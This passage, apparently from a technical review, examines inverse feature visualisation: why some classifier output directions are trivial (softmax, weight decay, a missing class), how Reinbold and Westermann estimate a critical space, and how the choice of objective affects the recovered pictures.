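| Adam | through the gradient | fell by 81% |
| AdamW | directly on the weights | more than doubled |

Adam and AdamW divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the steps no longer cancel across classes. In the extreme case, only the signs remain. For the castle photograph, $(-0.33, 0.24, 0.09)$ becomes $(-1, 1, 1)$, which sums to 1; with ten classes the sum would be 8. The loss therefore now changes $s$. Weight decay that is added to the gradient can eventually flip some of these signs and bring the sum back down. Decay applied directly to the weights cannot flip them, and Zhao and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the sum then settles at a nonzero value.

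They also tracked the smallest singular value of $W$, which matters for the critical space because any weight vector $x$ with $x^T W = 0$ is a trivial objective. The value fell close to zero with SGD and rose with AdamW, but validation accuracy hardly changed in a series of runs that blended Adam into AdamW. High accuracy therefore does not indicate that $(1, \dots, 1)$ is trivial. Since decoupled decay is now the default in many optimisers, many current classifiers may lack this trivial direction.

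### When the sum does not vanish

Without weight decay, exact gradient descent leaves $s$ at its initial value. With the usual random initialisation, $s/\sqrt n$ is about as long as the weight vector of a single class, so the objective $(1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt n$ is initially about as responsive as a single logit. It can become less responsive than individual logits as the other weights grow, but it does not become trivial.

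Rounding can even make the sum grow. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied very long training without weight decay in 32-bit arithmetic. Once the correct logit exceeds all the others by about 16, the computer rounds its gradient to zero, while the tiny gradients of the other classes stay nonzero. The gradients then no longer cancel, and the average class weight vector drifts away from the average hidden vector. This drift reinforces itself, and both averages grow exponentially. The growth caused sudden jumps in the loss, and computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed them.

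Classifiers that allow several labels per image usually replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. If only the first label is correct, the entries of $p - t$ add up to 1.11. With sigmoids, raising all the logits by the same amount changes the predictions, so the loss affects $s$, and there is no reason to expect $s$ to be zero.

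Too little training has a similar effect to no weight decay. Most of the initial sum remains when the product of learning rate, decay strength and number of steps is far below 1 (or below $1-\beta$ with momentum).

### A class missing from the training data

The softmax and weight decay account for $(1, \dots, 1)$ but not for $e_4$. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) found that the entries of $s$ are the only independent quantities that gradient training of a cross-entropy classification layer conserves for any data, in the limit of very small steps. Any further trivial direction must therefore come from something particular to the network or its data, and a missing class is a plausible candidate.

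If no training image belongs to class 4, then $t_4$ is always zero and the gradient for $w_4$ is $p_4 h$. Every image pushes $w_4$ away from its own hidden vector, and no image pushes it back. The pushes fade as the network assigns class 4 a smaller probability. Meanwhile weight decay pulls $w_4$ towards zero, and the two forces balance when

$$w_4 = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\overline{p_4 h},$$

where the bar stands for the average over the training images. Suppose $p_4$ is about one in a million and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. Then $w_4$ is at most about a hundredth as long as a typical hidden vector. The other classes need much longer weight vectors to tell their images apart, so by comparison logit 4 barely moves from its constant $b_4$.

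All the pushes point away from hidden vectors, so $w_4$ ends up roughly opposite to their average. If the hidden vectors differ little along that direction, logit 4 could also be almost constant even with a longer $w_4$.

These explanations are untested. Reinbold and Westermann attribute $e_4$ to a dead neuron, but a logit has no ReLU to hold it at zero. It is a linear function of $h$, so it can only be constant if $w_4$ is zero or $h$ does not vary along $w_4$. Inspecting row 4 of $W$ would test the first possibility, and summing the rows would test the explanation of $(1, \dots, 1)$. Their method deliberately ignores the weights so that it works for any architecture.

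### What a constant objective does to a picture

With $k = 0$ and no regulariser, gradient ascent on a constant logit leaves the starting image unchanged, as it does for a dead unit. Adding a penalty supplies a gradient, which moves the image towards one that minimises the penalty. If the optimisation uses a sigmoid to convert unbounded numbers into pixels, a penalty on the squares of those numbers leads to uniform mid-grey. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels leads to a single flat colour. Random shifts and rotations, another common regulariser, add no gradient, so the starting image stays the same.

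An almost constant logit is more likely to mislead. Its gradient is tiny but still has a direction. Gradient ascent with a fixed step size would barely change the starting image, but an optimiser that rescales small gradients, such as Adam, might produce a fully developed picture. If $w_4$ does point away from the average hidden vector, a picture for class 4 would show whatever suppresses the hidden units that are active in most training images. It would contain no information about class 4, because the network has learned nothing about that class.

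The direction $(1, \dots, 1)$ also affects images made for other objectives. When it is trivial and $k = 0$, adding a multiple of it to an objective doesn't change the gradient, so two runs with the same start and the same steps pass through the same images. With ten classes, for example, raising the first logit, $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, has the same gradient as lowering the sum of the other nine, $(0, -1, \dots, -1)$. Subtracting the average of the other nine logits from the first, to see what distinguishes the first class, only multiplies the original gradient by 10/9.

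Scaling the objectives to length 1 breaks the exact match. The vector $(0, -1, \dots, -1)$ has length 3, so after rescaling its gradient is a third of that for $e_1$. Optimisation is therefore slower, and a penalty of fixed strength is three times as strong relative to the objective. The final images can therefore differ, even though both objectives rank all images identically.

In a classifier where $s$ is not zero, as after training with AdamW, each logit contains a shared term:

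$$y_i = \left(w_i - \tfrac{s}{n}\right)^T h + \tfrac{1}{n}\,s^T h + b_i.$$

The term $s^T h/n$ is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the softmax. Ascent on a single logit can still increase this term, so part of the resulting image may show something that raises every logit equally without affecting which class the network predicts. Objectives whose logit weights sum to zero, such as "impala" minus "hartebeest", avoid this because the shared term cancels.

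## Experiments that try to recover a known objective

Reinbold and Westermann tested the inversion on pictures they made themselves, so that they knew each picture's objective. They chose several hundred target objectives, ran feature visualisation on each, and then computed an objective from each finished picture and its derivatives, without using the target.

The first of two measures of success is the angle between the chosen objective and the recovered one. The inversion cannot determine the sign, so this measure is the smaller of the angles to the recovered vector and to its negative, and it lies between 0 and 90 degrees. Two random directions are typically about 75 degrees apart by this measure in ten dimensions and 88 degrees in 512.

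The other is a stability test. They take a finished picture, optimise it for another 500 steps with the recovered objective as the target, and use SSIM to compare the picture before and after. If the recovered objective is right, the picture is already at a peak and should hardly change. The angle alone cannot show this, because different objectives can share a picture. For comparison, they repeat the test with the chosen objective, the feature response and a random objective.

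The set-up favours the inversion. The pictures come from the same network that inverts them, the inversion uses the correct cosine exponent ($k = 2$ in the main experiments), and no regulariser blurs or shifts the image. After the usual optimisation with Adam, several hundred steps of L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the score, bring each picture closer to its peak. Failure would be strong evidence against the method, but success would show only that it works when the picture's origin is fully known.

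### Sampling objectives by sparseness

People who use feature visualisation mostly want pictures of one unit or a few. Test objectives drawn as random directions would include almost none of this kind, because in a space with many units, almost every random direction puts some weight on nearly all of them.

Reinbold and Westermann therefore control how concentrated the weights are. They use a measure from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, which for a vector of $n$ weights is

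$$\text{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt n - \sum_i |x_i| \,/\, \|x\|}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

Sparseness equals 1 when a single weight is nonzero and 0 when all the weights have the same size. With ten units, an objective with equal weights on two units and zero on the rest has a sparseness of 0.81, and one with equal weights on four has a sparseness of 0.54. A random direction in 100 dimensions typically has a sparseness of about 0.2.

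For each objective, they draw a sparseness uniformly between 0 and 1, then adjust a random direction until it has that sparseness. All weights are zero or positive. They then add single-unit objectives to the sample.

This choice of sample also affected their search for the critical space. An earlier version of the search used optimisation, but they dropped it as unreliable. When they trained it on random directions, it tended to find a subspace that gave correct answers for other random directions but wrong ones for single units.

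### 512 filters in GoogLeNet

The baseline experiment uses inception4c, a hidden layer of the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet. The layer has 512 filters, each of which responds to one pattern at every position in the image. To get one value per filter, Reinbold and Westermann take the maximum over each 3 × 3 patch of positions and then average the maxima. They test 150 sampled objectives and 150 single filters, and search all 512 dimensions.

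The recovered objectives lie about 10 degrees from the chosen ones, with very few outliers. The feature responses lie about 45 degrees from the chosen objectives and vary widely. Estimating a picture's objective from the filters it excites would therefore be much less accurate, even though setting $k = 2$ had already pushed the response towards the objective.

Nearly all the pictures also stayed much the same when the optimisation continued with the recovered objective. They changed clearly more when the target was the feature response, often about as much as with a random objective. Pixel-difference maps showed the same pattern, with strong fine-grained changes for both the feature response and the random objective. A picture is therefore usually not a peak for the combination of filters it excites.

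SSIM was below 1 even when the chosen objective itself was the target. Reinbold and Westermann attribute this to Adam, which has no record of past gradients at the start of a new run, so its first steps can be large even at a peak and can move the picture to a different peak. A drop in SSIM is evidence against a recovered objective only if it is clearly larger than the drop for the chosen objective.

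The method also worked on SRNet, a network that upscales low-resolution renderings of 3D surfaces. For 64 filters in one of its hidden layers, every recovered objective was within 5 degrees of the chosen one.

### Ten output units

The main experiment for trivial solutions uses DenseNet, a small classifier with about 0.8 million weights. Reinbold and Westermann trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one version, the ten-class network, on all ten classes and another, the nine-class network, without any images of class 4. Both have ten output units, so the nine-class network still has a unit for class 4.

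The feature response consists of the ten logits, with no pooling. For each network, the experiment used 290 sampled objectives and the ten single units, and produced one picture for each with $k = 2$. Each picture took about two seconds, so all 300 took roughly ten minutes per network.

Searching the full ten-dimensional space recovered objectives that did not resemble the chosen ones. This problem had only ten weights to recover, compared with 512 for GoogLeNet, so the failure needed an explanation other than the number of unknowns.

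To find it, they calculated what share of each chosen objective's squared length lay along each left-singular vector of $Z_k(y)\,Dy$. The inversion returns the vector with the smallest singular value, so it is right only if nearly all of the objective lies along that vector. This was true in GoogLeNet, but in the ten-class network a significant share lay along the vector with the second-smallest singular value, and in the nine-class network along the vector with the third-smallest.

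The directions with the smallest singular values were the same for every picture, whatever the objective. There was one such direction in the ten-class network and two in the nine-class network. The inversion returned these directions instead of the objectives, as expected of trivial solutions.

The shared direction did not change from picture to picture, although the algebra showed that with $k = 2$ the trivial objective usually tilts with the feature response. For $(1, \dots, 1)$ it stays fixed only if the logits add up to zero, so their total in the ten-class network was probably small compared with the size of the response.

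### Estimating the critical space

Computing the critical space exactly would require the Jacobian at every possible image. Reinbold and Westermann instead estimate it from a sample of Jacobians, using a procedure they call Algorithm 1. They applied it to the first 32 of the 300 pictures for each network. It runs as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each Jacobian $Dy$.
2. For each picture, collect the left-singular vectors whose singular values are below a fraction $\rho$ of the largest one. The subspace they span is an approximate co-kernel.
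3. Take two of these subspaces and merge them into one that contains only the directions they roughly share.
4. Repeat step 3 until a single subspace remains.
5. Return its orthogonal complement as the critical space.

The merging in step 3 uses principal angles, which measure how closely two subspaces align. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors at right angles to the pairs already found. An angle of zero means the two subspaces share that direction.

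Algorithm 1 keeps every pair of vectors up to 45 degrees apart and drops the rest. An exact intersection would keep only the pairs at zero degrees, but estimated co-kernels never match perfectly. The algorithm then replaces each remaining pair with a single vector on the arc between them, at a position that depends on how many pictures each subspace represents. If the first subspace combines three pictures and the second comes from one, the new vector lies a quarter of the way from the first subspace's vector to the second's.

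In the earlier network with three logits, $(\cos t, \sin t, -\cos t - \sin t)$, for example, the co-kernels at $t = 0$ and $t = \pi/2$ are planes that share $(1, 1, 1)$, so the first principal angle is zero. The remaining directions are $(2, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2, -1)$, which are 60 degrees apart if their signs are ignored. Algorithm 1 drops them and keeps $(1, 1, 1)$, which is the correct answer.

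If the two pictures were at $t = 0$ and $t = 0.5$ instead, the remaining directions would be only 33 degrees apart. Algorithm 1 would keep them, treat a plane as trivial and leave a critical space of one dimension instead of two. Adding the picture at $t = \pi/2$ would correct this, because its direction is more than 45 degrees from the merged one. The estimate therefore needs pictures made for clearly different objectives.

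The threshold $\rho$ sets how small a singular value must be for its direction to count as trivial. If $\rho$ is too low, the algorithm finds no trivial directions, and if it is too high, the algorithm also includes directions that affect the outputs. Reinbold and Westermann search the range between 0 and 1 for values of $\rho$ that produce critical spaces of different dimensions, and try each space in turn. Finding one space took about half a second.

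### Recovery in each space

For the ten-class network, the search produced a single critical space with nine dimensions. The direction it excluded was approximately $(1, \dots, 1)$. For the nine-class network, it produced the same nine-dimensional space and another with eight dimensions, which excluded both $(1, \dots, 1)$ and $e_4$. Reinbold and Westermann then inverted all 300 pictures in each space:

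| Network | Dimensions searched | Directions removed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class | 10 | none | failed |
| Ten-class | 9 | $(1, \dots, 1)$ | worked well |
| Nine-class | 10 | none | failed |
| Nine-class | 9 | $(1, \dots, 1)$ | did not work well |
| Nine-class | 8 | $(1, \dots, 1)$ and $e_4$ | worked well |

The comparison between the two networks is the most persuasive part of the experiment. They were trained similarly, except that one was missing a class, and that network had an additional trivial direction, which was the unit for the missing class. Removing this direction was necessary because the space that worked for the ten-class network was not enough for the other. The result does not depend on knowing why either direction became trivial, although the softmax and weight decay offer a good explanation for $(1, \dots, 1)$.

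Having fewer weights to recover is unlikely to explain the improvement. Two random directions are about 75 degrees apart in ten dimensions and about 73 degrees apart in eight, so removing two dimensions makes guessing only slightly easier.

Reinbold and Westermann plot the angles for the output units but give no average to compare with GoogLeNet's 10 degrees. An average would not be directly comparable anyway, because for the output units they project both the chosen and the recovered objective onto the set of objectives allowed by the critical space before measuring the angle. An angle of zero therefore shows that the recoverable part is correct, but not whether the part removed by the projection is.

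### How much the projection removes

The sampled objectives can lose a great deal, because their weights are never negative and therefore all lean towards $(1, \dots, 1)$. Take a unit-length objective $x$ with ten non-negative weights and a sparseness of 0.5. Hoyer's formula gives the sum of its weights:

$$\sum_i x_i = \sqrt{10} - 0.5\,(\sqrt{10} - 1) \approx 2.08.$$

The component of $x$ along $(1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{10}$ is this sum divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or 0.66. Its square is 0.43, so about 43% of the squared length of the objective lies along the direction that the critical space excludes. If the logits add up to zero, the inversion loses exactly this component.

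A perfect inversion would return an objective 41 degrees from the chosen one. After projection, the reported angle would be zero.

The loss varies with the sparseness:

| Objective | Share of squared length along $(1, \dots, 1)$ |
|---|---|
| Single unit | 10% |
| Sparseness 0.5 | 43% |
| Sparseness 0.1 | 87% |
| All weights equal | 100% |

Averaged over all values of sparseness between 0 and 1, the projection removes 47% of the objective's squared length, so the experiment tests the recovery of little more than half of a typical sampled objective. The projection removes more in the nine-class network, where it also removes the weight on class 4. There, it removes about 50% on average from objectives with a sparseness of 0.5.

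Whether this matters depends on what the inversion is for. In the ten-class network, it can still identify which single unit a picture shows, because each unit's projection is much closer to that unit than to any other, but it cannot recover the exact weights of a combination. For example, it cannot distinguish a set of positive weights on five classes from the same set with a constant added to the weights of all ten classes.

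In the nine-class network, the projection reduces $e_4$, one of the ten single-unit test objectives, to zero, so its angle is undefined. If the computed directions are slightly off, a small remainder is left and an angle can be computed, but it has little meaning.

### How far the choice of space affects the result

Reinbold and Westermann estimate the critical space from 32 of the 300 pictures on which they test it. Such an overlap can make a method look better than it is, but the effect is probably small here, because the estimate consists of only one or two directions and nearly nine tenths of the test pictures were not used to find them. Inverting only the other 268 pictures would have ruled out this effect.

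Choosing between critical spaces also requires knowing the true objectives. Algorithm 1 returned two spaces for the nine-class network, and nothing in its output indicates which to use. The recommended procedure is to make pictures for a set of known objectives, see which space recovers them best, and use that space for pictures whose objective is unknown. With so few candidates, the best space is unlikely to have been selected by chance. But anyone who wants to invert a single unknown picture must first run this experiment on the network.

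The order in which the algorithm merges the pictures can also change the result. Suppose three pictures each have one near-zero direction, and these directions lie in the same plane at 0, 30 and 55 degrees. Merging the first two gives a direction at 15 degrees. The third is 40 degrees away, so the algorithm keeps it and returns a trivial direction at about 28 degrees. If the algorithm starts with the directions at 0 and 55 degrees, it drops both, and the result contains no trivial direction. Reinbold and Westermann acknowledge that the order matters but report no comparison of different orders. The order should make little difference for directions as consistent as those in the two DenseNets, but it would matter more for a direction that is only almost trivial and varies between pictures.

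Using optimised pictures carries a further risk. At a picture's peak, the Jacobian has a near-zero direction that corresponds to the picture's own objective, in addition to any trivial ones. Merging is supposed to discard the directions that come from objectives, because they differ between pictures. But non-negative objectives with low sparseness all lie close to $(1, \dots, 1)$, so a sample with many of them could produce $(1, \dots, 1)$ even in a network where it is not a trivial direction.

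The singular vectors are evidence against this in the two DenseNets, since the chosen objectives appeared on a separate vector from the shared ones. Estimating the critical space from photographs or random noise would avoid the problem, because images not optimised for anything have no such extra direction. The critical space is defined over all inputs, so these images would be an equally valid sample.

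### Correct objectives that still change the picture

In the stability test on the output units, every recovered objective that was far from the chosen one had a low SSIM, so a high SSIM was a good sign that the inversion had worked. This is useful because someone can run the test on a picture without knowing its objective.

Plain gradient ascent might not have given the same result. With $k = 0$, it would leave the picture unchanged under a trivial objective, so the wrong answer would pass with an SSIM of 1. Adam can still change the picture considerably when the objective is only approximately trivial.

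A low SSIM is harder to interpret, because some pictures fell below 0.7 even when Reinbold and Westermann continued the optimisation with the chosen objective. They call these pictures unstable. The inversion could not recover their objectives accurately because the feature visualisation had not found a stable peak.

Another group of pictures was stable under the chosen objective but changed a lot when the recovered objective became the target, even though the inversion had recovered the objective accurately after projection. All of these pictures came from objectives with a notable share of their length in the removed directions. Reinbold and Westermann take this as evidence that adding a multiple of these directions to an objective slightly changes which images score highly.

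This could happen in the ten-class network in two ways. The total of the logits may vary a little between images, so that $(1, \dots, 1)$ is only approximately trivial, or it may be constant but not zero. A constant total would not change how the images rank when $k = 0$, but it can when $k = 2$, because the score contains the cube of the combined response. In that case, only a total of exactly zero would make the chosen and recovered objectives rank all images the same way.

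Under both explanations, recovery should be worse for objectives with a larger removed part, as it was. At a sparseness of 0.1, the part along $(1, \dots, 1)$ is 2.6 times as long as the rest of the objective, compared with a third as long for a single unit, so even a small departure from zero can matter. In the nine-class network, $e_4$ may also make recovery worse. Training only pushed logit 4 down, so its nearly constant value was probably well below zero. Measuring the total of the logits and the value of logit 4 over a set of images would show which explanation is right.

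When the picture is unknown, discarding every result with a low SSIM removes the wrong objectives but also some correct ones, a loss that Reinbold and Westermann note. If these results are kept, a user cannot tell from the SSIM alone which of them are correct.

### Later work

These results date from 2020 and come from small networks. The evidence for trivial solutions among output units comes from two versions of one ten-class classifier. No published replication or extension of the experiments is known as of October 2026. The work seems to have remained a preprint, since dblp's bibliography page for Christian Reinbold, last updated in April 2024, lists no journal or conference version.

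The closest follow-ups are two bachelor theses that Reinbold supervised, *Robustness of Inverse Feature Visualization* and *Inverting Feature Visualization Using Image Priors*, both listed on his university page, *M.Sc. Christian Reinbold*. They match limitations that the 2020 paper raised: the picture must be nearly optimal, and it must be made without a regulariser that favours natural-looking images.

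More recent work on inverting networks mostly addresses a different problem. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, trains a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images whose internal features match those of a given image. It goes from features to images, while inverse feature visualisation goes the other way, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the DenseNet experiments. A direct test on a current classifier would need only its last layer's weights to check for trivial directions, and a few hundred pictures to see whether removing those directions restores recovery of the objective.

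## Experiments that change the objective

The main recovery experiments on output units maximised a weighted sum of logits multiplied by the square of the cosine ($k = 2$). Other objectives produce different pictures, and some make it much harder to recover the objective from a picture.

### The logit, the probability and the log-probability

To make a picture of class $c$, one can maximise its logit $y_c$, its probability $p_c$ or the logarithm of that probability. Differentiating each with respect to the logits shows how much weight it puts on every class:

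$$\nabla_y\, y_c = e_c, \qquad \nabla_y \log p_c = e_c - p, \qquad \nabla_y\, p_c = p_c\,(e_c - p).$$

Here $p$ is the list of class probabilities. The weights for the logit stay fixed throughout the optimisation, while those for the other two change with the image. The entries of $e_c - p$ always add up to zero, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For three classes, with the first as the target, the weights are as follows:

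| Current logits | Logit | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | (0.22, −0.11, −0.11) |
| (0, 10, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (0.00005, −0.00005, 0.00000) |
| (10, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.00009, −0.00005, −0.00005) | (0.00009, −0.00005, −0.00005) |

In the last row, the network is already almost certain of the target. The log-probability's gradient is multiplied by about 0.00009, so plain gradient ascent on it stalls, while the logit can continue to rise. Gradient ascent on the probability also stalls in the second row, where the network is almost certain of a different class. How badly an objective stalls depends on the optimiser, because Adam rescales small gradients and would undo much of this shrinkage.

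Simonyan and colleagues had a different reason for choosing logits, namely that a probability can rise because other classes fall. That reason is weaker than it looks if the logits have a fixed total, as they do when the class weight vectors sum to zero. Raising one logit then lowers the total of the others by the same amount. With $n$ classes and gradients taken with respect to the image,

$$\nabla y_c = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\nabla\Big(y_c - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq c} y_j\Big),$$

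$$\nabla \log p_c = (1-p_c)\Big(\nabla y_c - \sum_{j\neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\,\nabla y_j\Big).$$

Both objectives raise the target class relative to an average of the other classes. The logit weights the other classes equally, while the log-probability weights each by its share of the remaining probability, so it mostly raises the target relative to the most probable of them.

Their objection still partly holds. If the logits change from (2, 5, −4) to (2, 0.5, 0.5), the total stays at 3 and the target logit stays at 2, but the target's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.69. An image could produce this change by lowering a strong rival's logit and raising a weak one's, without adding any evidence for the target.

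A high logit does not guarantee that the network chooses the class, because cross-entropy training only constrains the differences between logits. With logits of 10, 12 and 0, for example, the first class has a probability of only 0.12. If the sum of the logits is not fixed, ascent on one logit can also raise all of them by the same amount, which does not change the log-probability.

### Evidence for preferring logits

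Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability. They found the results "not visually prominent" and took this as confirmation of their reasoning, but published no examples or measurements.

Their penalty on image size could have had the same effect. They subtract $\lambda$ times the squared length of the image from the score, so at an optimum the image equals the gradient of the score divided by $2\lambda$. The gradient of the probability contains the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is never more than 0.25 and is close to zero when $p_c$ is near 0 or 1. Unless they also reduced $\lambda$, maximising the probability would tend to produce fainter images, even if it weighted the classes just as well.

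*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, again from experience rather than measurement. It gives the explanation of Simonyan and colleagues as the standard one and adds a rival, that the softmax is simply harder to optimise through. A common remedy in work on adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier) is to rewrite the objective with the logarithm of the sum in the softmax:

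$$\log p_c = y_c - \log \sum_j e^{y_j}.$$

Maximising the log-probability instead of the probability removes the factor $p_c$ from the gradient, so the optimisation no longer stalls when the target class is unlikely. It did not seem to work any better, which is evidence against this factor as the main cause. We still cannot tell whether stalling or weighting is responsible, because the log-probability still stalls when the target is almost certain and still gives the strongest rival class the most weight among the rivals. Rescaling every gradient to the same length would remove the stalling and leave only the difference in weighting.

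*Feature Visualization* also found that a strong learned model of natural images fixes the problem, whatever its cause, and that the probability can then be a principled objective. The preference for logits therefore holds for the lighter regularisers. The evidence for that preference is researchers' impressions.

### Class images in pathology

The most recent support for logits comes from Gustav and colleagues, who report that raw class logits gave the most coherent and recognisable images. Their classifier is a linear layer on top of UNI, a vision transformer trained on pathology images. They trained only the linear layer, using the cross-entropy loss.

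For the nine tissue classes, they used 100,000 small image patches from 86 slides of colorectal cancer, and the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.92. For the eleven cancer classes, they used patches from a public collection of tumour slides and reached 0.86. For each task, all the class images came from a single trained model.

Gustav and colleagues make the statement about logits in one sentence of their methods, without naming the alternatives or reporting a comparison. They did measure how recognisable the logit images were, by asking four pathologists to label them and a set of real patches. For the tissue classes, agreement between the pathologists (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) fell from 0.75 on the real patches to 0.31 on the generated images.

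Some tissues remained easy to identify. Fat showed up as large empty vacuoles with thin walls, and lymphocytes as dense fields of small nuclei. The pathologists had more trouble distinguishing smooth muscle from the connective tissue around tumours, since both contain elongated cells and stain similarly.

The cancer classes were harder to identify. The generated images for colon, lung and prostate adenocarcinoma all showed similar glands, and the pathologists reached almost no consensus on the exact cancer type. They also agreed less on real patches of these cancers, so the generated images account for only part of the difficulty.

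The choice of objective may account for another part. Maximising the logit for colon cancer can favour glands that also raise the logit for rectal cancer. Because the eleven logits have a fixed total, maximising one is the same as minimising the sum of the other ten, and rectal cancer has only a tenth of the weight in that sum. Maximising the log-probability would give rectal cancer nearly all of the weight once the image resembled a bowel tumour and rectal cancer was the only other likely class. The resulting image might show more clearly what separates the two classes, although it might also look less like a tumour. Gustav and colleagues do not report trying this.

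They also trained the last layer with AdamW, so the logits may not sum to a constant. If they don't, a class image could also contain features that raise every logit.

### What the cosine term rewards

Multiplying the combined response by a power of the cosine makes the objective depend on every unit, including those with a weight of zero. This suits *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, where each picture represents an average of many activation vectors. The picture should reproduce the proportions between the units in that average, and exciting only one unit very strongly would not do so.

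*Probing the Probes* maximises only the cosine and also ignores the length of its concept vectors. Each vector comes from a linear classifier that separates the activations of images with and without a concept, such as "car". For all 148 concepts in the study, the classifier separated its training images perfectly. Without a penalty on the weights, further training then keeps lengthening the vector, so its length has no meaning.

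For a classifier's output units, the cosine term and the probability can rank images differently. Take the objective $e_1$ with $k = 2$ and two images with logits (4, 0, 0) and (4, −4, −4). The first image scores 4 and the second only 1.33, because its negative logits increase the angle between the response and $e_1$. But the target's softmax probability is higher for the second image, at 0.999 compared with 0.965 for the first.

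The cosine term therefore penalises non-target logits that are far from zero in either direction, whereas the probability only penalises high ones. If the logits always add up to zero, the non-target logits cannot all be zero while the target logit is high. With ten classes, the cosine is then at most 0.95, which it reaches when the other nine logits are equal. Maximising the cosine produces an image with no clear second-ranked class, which is a different goal from making the target as likely as possible.

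### Recovering objectives without the cosine term

Reinbold and Westermann removed the cosine term ($k = 0$) from both the feature visualisation and the inversion and repeated their experiments on hidden layers. They used DenseNet's dense3 layer, which has 342 filters, and the GoogLeNet layer from their baseline experiment, which has 512. They began with a few dozen filters and added more in stages.

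| Layer | Filters included | Recovery with $k = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, dense3 | 160 | much better than using the feature response |
| DenseNet, dense3 | more than 288 | almost all objectives wrong by 70 to 90 degrees |
| GoogLeNet, inception4c | 96 | accuracy starts to fall |
| GoogLeNet, inception4c | more than 256 | most objectives at right angles to the correct one |
| SRNet, eighth residual block | 64 | errors below 20 degrees |

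With $k = 2$, adding filters increased the errors only slightly. In SRNet, which upscales renderings of 3D surfaces, the cosine term reduced the largest error from just under 20 degrees to 5. SRNet's inputs are depth values and surface directions rather than photographs, so the method is not limited to image classifiers.

The DenseNet pictures for 160 filters were also stable. When Reinbold and Westermann continued the optimisation with the recovered objective, SSIM never fell below 0.89.

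The number of filters matters because the inversion picks the objective with the smallest gradient. For a given picture, every objective possible with 160 filters is still possible with 342, since the extra filters can have zero weight. Adding filters can therefore only reduce the smallest gradient or leave it unchanged. In practice, the correct objective never has a gradient of exactly zero, so with enough filters, some other combination may have a smaller one.

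This failure differs from the one in the output layer, where the same one or two directions caused the failure for every picture. With many filters and $k = 0$, each chosen objective was spread over many singular vectors. Reinbold and Westermann conclude that a critical space of the kind Algorithm 1 finds, which leaves out directions with small singular values, would not be enough to restore recovery.

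The cosine term helps recover the objective by pushing the feature response towards it during feature visualisation and by favouring candidates close to the feature response during the inversion. Favouring these candidates cannot explain all of the accuracy at $k = 2$, because the objectives recovered from GoogLeNet were much closer to the chosen objectives than the feature responses were.

The sharp peaks that ReLU networks can have with $k = 0$ may also contribute to the failures, but they alone would not explain why recovery worked for small sets of filters and failed for large sets in the same layer.

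Even with the cosine term and $k = 2$, the inversion failed for the output units until Reinbold and Westermann removed the trivial directions. The term favours the feature response, but it cannot compensate for an objective whose gradient is almost exactly zero at every image.

They also ran both DenseNet classifiers' output units with $k = 0$, but report the results only as charts in the supplement, without discussing them. These runs could help explain why some pictures in the main experiment still changed when their objectives were recovered accurately. With $k = 0$, the changes should disappear if the sum of the logits is constant but not zero, and persist if it varies between images.

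### Turning a filter into one value

The hidden-layer results also depend on how the method combines a convolutional filter's values, one for every position in the image, into a single feature response. Output units do not need this step. The simplest choices are to average the values or to use only the unit at the centre.

Averaging a filter's values can cancel out the pattern it detects. For example, if a filter subtracts each pixel from the next in a row of four pixels $a, b, c, d$, its values are $b-a$, $c-b$ and $d-c$, which add up to $d-a$. This sum doesn't depend on $b$ or $c$, so ascent on the average would only change the ends of the row.

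Reinbold and Westermann make this point with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector whose weights add up to zero. Averaging its output over an image cancels everything except near the border. If a filter's weights do not add up to zero, the average mainly measures overall brightness or colour. Two such filters applied to the same image would have nearly proportional averages, so some combination of them would be almost constant. The averaging would then create a nearly trivial solution that the filters themselves do not have.

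Using only the centre unit avoids this cancellation, but the picture then depends on how much of the image affects that unit, so pictures from different layers or networks become hard to compare. Such comparisons are the purpose of inverse feature visualisation.

Reinbold and Westermann instead take the largest value in each small patch and then average these maxima. In the four-pixel example, the rows $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ both have an average filter value of 1/3. Taking the larger of each neighbouring pair of filter values before averaging gives 1 and 0.5, so the row with more upward steps scores higher. They suggest that plain averaging may be enough if the values have already passed through a ReLU or max-pooling, since both break the linear relationship that causes the cancellation.

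The paper compares the three options on the first 80 filters of dense3. With $k = 0$, recovery was close to perfect for the averaged maxima but failed for the plain average and the centre unit. With $k = 2$, all three gave accurate results. The cancellation cannot explain why the centre unit failed, because that option involves no sum over positions. The paper offers no separate explanation.

Since a classifier's output layer has no positions to combine, this step cannot have produced the trivial solutions there.

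### Mixed classes

A plain sum of two logits can be high even when an image shows only one of the classes. The objective $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ gives the logits (8, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0) the same score of 5.66. Adding the cosine term with $k = 2$ lowers the first score to 2.83 and leaves the second at 5.66, so the balanced image scores higher. The balanced image also scores higher when the objective is the sum of the two log-probabilities, which is −8.0 for the first image and −1.4 for the second.

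The picture of a burning castle made from CaffeNet's castle and candle units shows that both classes can appear together, but maximising a plain sum of the two units does not ensure that they will.

*Feature Visualization* produced a black-and-white mosaic by adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, both from hidden layers. It also made series of pictures that change gradually from one neuron to another. To improve these, it shared some parameters between the pictures and added a term that kept their lower-layer activations similar. The smoothness of such a series therefore comes partly from the method, and does not show how the network itself combines the two neurons.

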